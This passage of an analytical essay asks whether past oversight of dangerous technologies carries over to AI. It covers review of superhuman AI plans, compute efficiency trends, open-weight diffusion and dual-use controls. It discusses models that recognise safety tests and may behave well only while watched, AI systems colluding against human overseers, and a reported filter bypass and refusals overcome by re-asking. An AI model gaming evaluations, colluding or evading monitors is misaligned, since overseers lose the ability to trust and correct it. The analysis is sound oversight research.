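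Soares had already objected to an earlier proposal of Drexler's, in which separate AI systems would each provide a limited service. He wrote the objection in July 2022 as a dialogue with an "imaginary" Drexler and warned that he was probably misunderstanding the real one. He thinks the split will fail because either the systems will be too limited, even together, to have the kind of intelligence that the hard problems need, or one of them will be intelligent enough and the whole problem of aligning it will remain, however the other work is divided. He adds that even if the divided systems are useful, somebody else will build an undivided one that rapidly improves and ends the world before the slower arrangement can save it.

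Drexler replied that Soares had confused two ideas. Drexler argues that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude against people under conditions that are fairly natural to set up, so his argument doesn't require weak systems. He makes a similar point about the open agency model, which separates roles, any of which an arbitrarily capable model could fill.

That reply deals with the first half of Soares's dilemma but accepts the second, since some of the systems may now be fully general and badly aligned. Drexler is betting that several such systems can be safe to use together even though none would be safe alone. A planner that hid a trap in its proposal would have to count on every critic missing it or keeping quiet, including critics it had never communicated with. The bet seems reasonable if the critics really differ from the planner, but poor if they are near copies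 of it.

The reply doesn't address Soares's last point, which is about competition, not whether anyone understands the plan. Drexler concedes something close to that point when he says that the world must make catastrophically dangerous goals impossible to achieve, and that this may take more human coordination than people can easily manage.

### A planner with no human equals

Laypeople have always overseen people who knew more than they did. Roosevelt could check one physicist's advice by asking others. If an AI is better than every human at the relevant work, the overseer has no human expert of equal skill to ask. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post that is optimistic that this problem can be solved, argues that current training methods depend on human supervision, and that humans won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably.

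Christiano's answer, that checking is generally easier than inventing, still helps here. A competent engineer can often find the flaw in a design that only a brilliant engineer could have produced. It is unclear how far this holds, particularly if the planner knows what the engineer will look for.

An AI's motives are also harder to judge than a person's. Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer to an expert are human failings that overseers know well. Roosevelt had a fair idea of what Bush wanted, but nobody has a comparable sense of what a new AI system is aiming at. An overseer would need to find that out before trusting its plan.

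The obvious remedy is to use other AI systems as reviewers. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss one serious flaw in ten. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share. At least 5% of the flaws then get past all three, which is 50 times as many as before. Adding a hundred more reviewers of the same kind would not bring the figure below 5%.

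Human reviewers have this problem too. British and German physicists, though on opposite sides of a war, both wrongly ruled out graphite for reactors. AI models seem more prone to it, because different laboratories train them on much of the same text with similar methods, and two copies of one model share all their training. A model whose copies approve its plan is much like Goldman's guru with a thousand followers.

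### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematics in 2026 gives the best evidence that people can safely use results they couldn't have found and don't yet understand. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999, concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of a set of two-position switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so a few hundred switches have more settings than the observable universe has atoms.

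The hypothesis said that no method can escape this kind of growth. For some fixed number c above zero, every method would need time of at least about 2^(cn). In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof that it is false, with a method that takes time of roughly

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

ignoring constants and smaller factors. The fraction that multiplies n here gets smaller as n grows, and eventually falls below any c one might choose, so the hypothesis fails.

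OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he hadn't verified the proof himself but that it was safe to treat the hypothesis as "toast". Xu's *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. He, Paturi and a third theorist, Ryan Williams, helped produce a clearer one before publication. OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements, so they had the kind of independence that made human reviewers worth trusting in the earlier cases.

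A person still has to check that the computer verified the right claim (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), but this is a far smaller job than checking the proof. For another set of AI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a reader who wants to check the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. Anthropic reports that two independent checking programs confirmed a 2026 proof that is 13 million lines of Lean long. A person reading one line a second without a break would need about five months to read it.

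This is an unusually safe way to delegate understanding. People read the aim themselves and leave the rest to an impartial checker whose result doesn't depend on how persuasive the author is. Failed attempts do little harm. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes the night in October when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts settling 372 open problems. The AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, and the others stayed open.

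Yudkowsky had allowed for this with his example of the ABC conjecture, but denied that a plan to save the world resembles such a proof. The new results don't help his opponents much on that point, because no proof checker exists for a plan about the world. A checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but plans usually fail because a premise is wrong. A computer could have certified the arithmetic behind the malaria campaign, but that arithmetic assumed DDT would keep killing mosquitoes. Castle Bravo's designers could have had a flawless proof of its yield based on the false assumption that lithium-7 would contribute nothing.

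Some researchers hope to write the relevant facts about the world into a formal model and check an AI's plans against it. This would be a real advance, since people could debate the model beforehand and reuse it for many plans. They would still have to judge whether the model was right, and the earlier experts got that judgment wrong. For now, proofs can cover parts of a plan, for example by showing that a piece of software meets its specification.

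The other difficulty is that someone can confirm a result without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student checking every step of a difficult proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and he had none. He understood the result properly only years later, after helping to write a different proof. He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding some of his field's best-known theorems and trusted the authors and other readers.

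Theorists are quickly coming to understand the new result. Some posted simpler refutations within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler one that appeared about a month after the first announcements. But the field doesn't expect such understanding to come by itself. STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Every submission must now include a video of an author explaining the work, and the *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. All listed authors must also be human and take responsibility for the paper.

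The rules may be needed, since STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years, even though no author may submit more than five. The organisers mainly want speakers who can answer questions and say what to try next, and are less worried about false theorems. Overseers of a plan need the same from their experts, and more urgently, because a plan, unlike a correct theorem, may have to change. All four historical projects had to change course, and each time somebody had to understand why the old approach was failing.

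### When the expert can recognise a test

If people can't check an AI's plan or find human experts who can, they may rely on the AI's track record, one of the three grounds for confidence that Soares considered and found inadequate. A track record is a good reason to trust astronomers' eclipse predictions, because an eclipse arrives on the same day whether or not anyone is watching. It is weaker evidence for trusting an AI that can tell when people are watching, because the AI might behave well only then.

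AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, which the company calls evaluation awareness. Such a model could show its testers the behaviour they hope to see, then behave differently once people are using it for real work.

A clean test record is harder to interpret when the model noticed it was being tested, though noticing doesn't prove that it would behave worse outside the test. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them as tests. A cautious overseer can rely fully on only the other 100, and may not know which ones those were.

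Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where they saw only what the government had declared. Developers can make AI tests more realistic and watch what models do in real work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. But monitoring is getting harder too. Several of the properties that make it possible are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release.

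Track records would have another limit even if no model could recognise a test. People usually learn how far to trust an expert by surviving the expert's mistakes. If the first really dangerous failure is fatal, as *AGI Ruin* argues, nobody will survive to learn from it. Christiano expects smaller failures first, but these will be instructive only if they resemble the large one, and they would resemble it less if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

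This depends mostly on Drexler's requirement that no single step should carry high stakes. Governments could meet it when building an international halt to AI development by starting with modest limits and tightening them as they learned what inspectors could detect. A pivotal act like Yudkowsky's is much harder to divide into small steps, because anyone attempting it is unlikely to melt a tenth of the world's GPUs as a trial and then ask permission to continue.

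## Do diffusion and falling costs break the comparison with AI?

AI capabilities spread from their first developers to many others within months, and the computing power needed to reproduce them falls severalfold each year. None of the four historical projects had to control anything that changed so fast. Overseers of AI could approve a sound plan and find its numbers out of date before their first review, though the speed of change doesn't make the plan harder to understand.

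### The frontier gets dearer while old abilities get cheaper

Building the most advanced AI costs more every year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to the *Publications* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At that rate, it spends close to $40 billion a year, more than the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP).

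Meanwhile, matching an earlier AI's abilities gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognise 93% of the pictures in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Part of the saving comes from cheaper chips and part from needing less arithmetic. For a language model, the arithmetic in training is roughly

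FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that it uses for each fragment of text, and D is the number of fragments it trains on. Researchers can design a model that uses only a few of its parameters at a time, which shrinks N, or find better text, so that the model learns as much from less of it.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how much computation this can save. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion fragments of text, using about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, trained on twice as much text but used only about 3.3 billion parameters at a time. It needed roughly a tenth of the computation and did better on tests.

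Pilz and colleagues write the whole relationship as

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent, f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance. Both conversions improve over time. This lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and increases the performance that a given budget buys (the performance effect).

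Suppose only a company with $1 billion can train an AI with some new ability, and the cost then falls tenfold each year. A university with $10 million can train one after two years, and a hobbyist with $100,000 after four. By then, the company's $1 billion buys training that would have cost $10 trillion at the start, so it still has by far the best AI.

In most markets, the company's lead would matter most. For a capability that could kill large numbers of people, a lead helps only if the stronger AI can stop the weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think this may be possible in computer security, where a leading developer could find and fix software flaws before others exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a very good protein-predicting model might not find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker model. For the danger that worries Yudkowsky, the access effect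 matters far more than who is ahead.

### Three times a year, or sixty?

In 2024, Epoch researchers published the best-known estimate of how fast the required computation falls. Using language models from 2012 to 2023, they fitted an equation relating performance to computation and date, and found that the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later training, which teaches models to reason through problems.

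In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about three a year, but for running a model rather than training one. They calculated what it cost to put each model through standard tests between April 2024 and late 2025, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of competition, they then looked only at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run these models, so they should sell at close to cost. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices left the factor of about three.

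*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, argues that the matching threes describe different things, so the match may not be confirmation. It attributes falling running costs mainly to companies training small models to imitate their large ones. It also estimates that improvements to the core learning method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a later correction to how developers sized their models.

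Much higher figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI (2025) summarises on the site of its governance team. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and works like this:

1. Choose a score on an index that averages ten AI tests.
2. Find the first model to reach it, then every later model that reached it with less training computation than any before.
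3. Draw a line through those models and read off the yearly fall.
4. Repeat for other scores, and combine the results.

The computation needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year. A weighted mean, with weights the author chose by judgement, was about 60, or a halving every two months. The two Alibaba models are within this range, since a tenfold fall in seven and a half months is about fortyfold in a year.

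The results for individual scores ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times a year, so the average may be misleading. For example, Grok 3, which its developer had trained with an enormous amount of computation, was the first model to reach one of the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth as much computation, but AI training had not become ten times more efficient in that week.

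A critic in the comments suspected that Grok 3 and one other wasteful model explained the whole result. The author reran the numbers without them, and the median stayed at 16 while the mean fell to 44. The critic conceded the point but still objected that developers increasingly train with the tests in mind, and that newer models reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to running. The newer Alibaba model is the more expensive of the two to run through the tests, despite being smaller. The critic did agree that three was too low, and forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year for one particular score. The author's best guess for the general rate was 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

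Other direct measurements fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used much the same method on another index and got a median of about 10, but describes the method as "quite unreliable". A writer in Epoch AI's newsletter also guesses 10, with a range of 2 to 50. About 10 seems the most sensible figure for a developer trying to catch up, who benefits from better data and copying as well as new algorithms, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

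### How long a fixed limit would last

Imagine a rule that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, the capability comes within the limit after

t = log(10^26 / 10^24) / log g = 2 / log₁₀ g years

| Yearly fall (g) | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
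| 3 | 4.2 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The bottom right figure is hard to believe. OpenAI used roughly 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. If a rate of 60 held for three years, someone could reproduce one of today's most capable systems with less than a hundredth of that compute, even though GPT-3 was much weaker. A rate measured over two hectic years may not last for another three. The first column of results is safer because, at the higher rates, it requires projecting only a year or two ahead.

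The Montreal Protocol's limits in tonnes kept their meaning because a tonne of CFC-12 does as much damage to the ozone layer today as it did in 1987. A fixed limit in FLOP would allow increasingly dangerous AI, because the same amount of computation produces more capable systems over time. Reviewing the controls every four years was also frequent enough for ozone, but in four years the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall 81-fold at the lowest rate in the table (threefold a year) and 10,000-fold at a rate of tenfold a year.

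Technical progress mostly helped the earlier overseers. The bifurcated needle made smallpox vaccination easier, and new refrigerants made it easier to give up CFCs. But most progress in AI efficiency makes a limit on AI harder to enforce.

Overseers could write regular cuts into the rule, as the Montreal delegates did with their schedule. But the delegates were deciding how fast to reduce something they could measure. The cuts for AI would have to keep pace with a rate that the experts can place only between 2 and 200 times a year.

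### What a halt to research would slow

All these estimates cover a period when companies were spending billions of dollars to make AI more efficient. A halt on research as well as large training runs would remove several causes of the fall in costs.

Researchers have to test new methods, and testing takes computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, partly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Without large experiments, researchers could still have ideas but would find it harder to tell which ones worked.

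Some past gains also grew only because developers kept building larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer with the older design it replaced. The modern version needed about a sixth of the computation at 10^15 FLOP and about one twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to the sizes of 2023 suggests that most of the measured progress came from that switch and the later correction to model size. If this is right, some of what looked like a stream of discoveries was two discoveries whose benefits grew as budgets rose, and that growth would stop if budgets stopped rising. The experiments were tiny, though, and the extrapolation goes about 100,000 times beyond their scale.

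Followers also rely on leaders. A small model is cheap largely because it learned from a large one, so its true cost includes a training run that a limit might have prevented. If nobody has trained a dangerous system when the limit takes effect, followers have none to imitate. If the limit takes effect a year later, the dangerous model may already be in use or copied.

We can only guess how much all this would slow the fall. If a halt left only the 30% a year that the sceptical essay attributes to the core learning method, a hundredfold fall would take nearly 18 years instead of two. That is probably too optimistic, because developers could still combine methods they already know. But the potential slowdown explains why MIRI wants a halt to cover research as well as the size of training runs. Covering research also makes the plan harder to enforce, because people can memorise an algorithm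 and take it to another laboratory.

### Months, where the bomb took years

Falling costs explain why capabilities can spread. Researchers measure the speed of this spread by how long ago the best AI was as good as its followers are now. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. In October, the lag in computer security was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 (Epoch AI). The open-weight and Chinese figures overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

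The British government's testers at AISI reached similar results with different tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they gave models 70 short hacking tasks and then a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on the short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got about as far as a model released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, leading open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months.

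A short lag can still mean a big difference in ability. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in computer security than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments can be right, since AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 was matching models from before then. *Are Open Models Catching Up*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then loses its lead as others work out what it did.

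The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even with the help of espionage. That gap is seven to twelve times as long as these AI lags.

But the comparison isn't exact. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The AI figures are backward-looking, so they cover only abilities that followers have already matched, and an unusually hard step could take followers much longer. In 1948, anyone estimating how far behind the Soviets were on the bomb had to guess the forward-looking gap, and the Americans guessed badly wrong.

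It is still hard to estimate how far China lags in AI. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The release is weaker evidence against Amodei's estimate than it may seem, because he was speaking only about hacking, and Epoch's October figure of six to seven months falls within his range.

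Nobody has built an AI that could end humanity, so nobody can measure how quickly a second developer would follow the first. Current lags between AI developers fit Yudkowsky's best case of three months to two years. That would leave very little time for diplomacy. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and even that wasn't long enough to reach agreement on the Baruch Plan.

### Copies that nobody can recall

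An open-weight model is a computer file. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Once the developer publishes it, anyone can copy it, and the developer cannot delete the copies.

Publication also removes most of the means of preventing misuse. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, repair a safeguard that fails, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that none of this works on a copy running on somebody else's machine. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the parameters can often undo that training. AISI didn't need to do so when DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused some of the hacking tasks, because asking again a few times was enough. A full attempt at the simulated network cost an estimated $1.19 with that model, compared with about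 $85 with the closed models, which got further.

Earlier overseers could ask laboratories to give up their smallpox samples, or wait for CFCs to break down. A published model doesn't decay, and limits on training runs don't affect it because it has already been trained.

Some developers limit access to a model before publishing it. In August 2026, Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, which beat leading American models on one hacking test, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). By October, Epoch AI was listing it as the top open-weight model for hacking. Epoch's researchers also used it to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack.

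Even if a company keeps its model's parameters secret, other developers can copy much of what the model can do by training a weaker model on its answers. Companies also legitimately use this technique, called distillation, to make cheap versions of their own products. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the training computation.

Competitors can also copy a model's capabilities by training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, and says that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

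Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in showing that their progress depends on its own. In Epoch AI's more modest assessment, distillation can cut the computation a follower needs severalfold, but probably not by enough to make up for having a tenth of a leader's computing power. Copies also perform worse as they get smaller. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its R1 model, the largest scored 62% on a hard science test and the smallest scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. A leader can also keep its best model to itself, so that followers can't copy it unless they steal its parameters.

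### The chip chokepoint, and how long it lasts

The best reply is that training a frontier AI takes equipment that very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. By contrast, CFCs had about 15 makers, and more than a dozen countries mine their own uranium.

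Restrictions on chips already seem to make a difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the Chinese company's own chips, has just 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The largest sites also seem hard to hide, since outsiders can make such estimates.

An H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a developer would need roughly 32,000 of them to complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Together they would draw some 45 megawatts, as much electricity as a town of several tens of thousands of homes. A building that held them would need its own power lines and cooling plant, so a government could find it much more easily than inspectors could find a centrifuge hall.

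At 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, which would fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Centrifuges shrank uranium enrichment similarly over about two decades. If the compute required fell tenfold each year, AI training would shrink this much in two years.

Limiting the supply of chips is also a weaker control when training runs are smaller. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, enough for about 6,000 simultaneous runs of 10^24 FLOP. When a run needs only a few hundred chips, overseers have to account for nearly every chip instead of watching a few dozen enormous sites.

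The advantage could therefore end if other countries learn to make advanced chips, or if a dangerous AI stops needing many of them. Epoch AI thinks the gap in computing power between America and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is uncertain about later years, because China could smuggle chips, rent them abroad or get better at making them. How soon a dangerous AI would need few chips depends on how much computation it takes to begin with, which nobody knows. If it takes 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the example above, and the requirement falls tenfold a year, 10^24 FLOP would be enough after four years. If the requirement falls threefold a year, reaching that level would take more than eight years.

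Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest users of computing power can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". On these figures, such oversight would probably work for a few years if research continues, and perhaps for much longer if it stops.

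## Does AI's dual-use character defeat the methods that worked before?

A technology is dual-use if the same material, equipment or knowledge serves both harmless and dangerous purposes. AI is an extreme case, since one model can help develop a medicine, repair a bank's software or break into the bank. This defeats most controls that depend on telling a good use from a bad one. Dual use matters less for a limit on how powerful an AI anyone may build, because such a limit applies whatever the AI is for.

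### Two scales

Every modern arms control agreement has limited something with a civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why some negotiations fail. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, uses two properties of a technology to explain whether negotiations succeed or fail.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production lines and operate in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which tends to increase as the technology gets cheaper. Integration matters because an inspector examining a widely used technology also sees a lot of other things.

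A technology is easiest to control when it is easy to recognise and has few uses. If it has few uses but is hard to recognise, states need intrusive inspections but can usually tolerate them. If it is easy to recognise but used everywhere, states can mostly monitor it from outside, as the naval powers did when they limited battleships in 1922. Technologies that are both hard to recognise and used everywhere fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose too many secrets.

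A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellite technology moved in the opposite direction. Once spacecraft could dock with satellites to repair them, they could also dock to sabotage them, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

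Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 29 cases and found none that contradicted it. But they rated both the technologies and how well each case fit the theory themselves, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. They count one of these, motor vehicles, as strong support, although they list no attempt to negotiate a limit. In another, modern biology, states did sign a treaty, though one without inspections.

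### Where uranium, CFCs, smallpox and AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe rated nuclear technology but not CFCs, the smallpox virus or AI. Their criteria suggest these positions:

| Technology | Can outsiders tell harmful use from useful? | How widely do people use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Not without inspection, since one plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | Narrowly, mainly for power and weapons |
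| CFCs | They hardly needed to, since ordinary use did the damage | Very widely, before the phase-out |
| Smallpox virus | Yes for an outbreak, no for a laboratory's stocks | Hardly at all |
| AI | Usually not | Widely, by companies and armed forces |

Smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol largely avoided the dual-use problem. Nobody wanted smallpox to spread, so field teams could try to stop every outbreak. CFCs damaged the ozone layer whatever they were used for, so governments could cut them all. Of the earlier efforts to control a danger, only the nonproliferation regime had to separate good uses from bad ones throughout. That task was easier because uranium has few uses and inspectors can measure its enrichment from a sample.

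Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and AI will be built into so many other things that states won't let outsiders inspect it. They call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable".

That is a forecast, because their cases cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out components such as microprocessors and general aids such as electricity. They acknowledge that most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and that no treaty limits them, but add that states had little to gain from limiting them. The absence of a treaty on electricity is therefore weak evidence of what governments would do if they thought AI might kill everyone.

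Where AI fits also depends on which danger is at issue. The problem for a government worried about autonomous weapons is distinguishing military from civilian AI. But for someone who shares Yudkowsky's fear, a superintelligence built to cure cancer is as dangerous as one built for an army. That makes AI look more like CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer whatever they were used for.

### Why one model does so many jobs

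AI chips mostly multiply large grids of numbers. The arithmetic is the same whether the numbers represent a protein, a sentence or a satellite photograph. A government that controls chip sales can therefore limit how much AI someone runs, but not what they use it for.

The overlap is greater when a single model has learned many subjects. A model that has learned how programs fail can help a programmer fix a flaw or a criminal exploit it. Biology has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom.

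### Drawing the line for a ban

A ban has to distinguish what is harmful from what is useful. In June 2026 the American government had to make that distinction quickly, just after Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong filters against dangerous requests, while Mythos 5, for a small number of organisations that defend computer systems, had fewer.

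On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using software that runs on American computers.

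Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the result a working "cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other companies' models could do the same and that defenders use this ability every day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with the company in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The two descriptions are compatible, since a tool for finding flaws can be both a weapon and routine equipment.

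Officials eventually began to decide access by user, first letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies return to Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June they lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

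When most users are honest, even a very good filter can block far more innocent people than criminals. Suppose a million people ask about software flaws and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that stops 99% of the criminals and 2% of everybody else will block 99 criminals and about 20,000 innocent people.

The innocent people include defenders. While Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an attack, filters on commercial models misclassified its questions as an attempt to carry one out. Its staff turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead, according to fdaudens in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*.

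Open-weight models help attackers too. In Epoch AI's experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks, even though such fixes are about as purely defensive as software gets. The government could shut off Anthropic's models within hours because they ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but nobody has that control over a model whose weights have been published.

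Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the dispute went to court. The Commerce Department kept its agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. Much of the dispute was about which uses to permit, because a model that can summarise a company's emails can also summarise intercepted ones.

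### Substitutes that give up the benefit

Chemists could replace CFCs because chlorine, which destroyed ozone, was not essential for cooling. With AI, the capability that makes a model dangerous is often the same one that makes it useful. For example, defenders and attackers both want a model that is good at finding security flaws, and making it worse at this makes it less valuable to both.

Safeguards against misuse can also block beneficial work, as they have in biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. An update in August cut these diversions by about 85%, so people could ask Fable about symptoms or laboratory results. But questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, although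 it expects AI to do the most good in biology and medicine. It plans to give vetted researchers more access, which again means screening users because it can't separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge.

Narrow tools are better substitutes. A program that only looks for tumours in X-rays can't hack into a bank, but it also can't write software or draft a contract. Unlike the big CFC producers, companies that sell general models would therefore lose much of their market if narrow tools replaced those models.

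### What an inspector could see

Inspectors need something they can observe without exposing secrets. With AI, outsiders can see large data centres and count chips. But the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, so counting chips doesn't show what the chips are used for.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips and says it uses all of them to serve customers. If it secretly sets aside a tenth of them for 90 days, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the hidden training run uses

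10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

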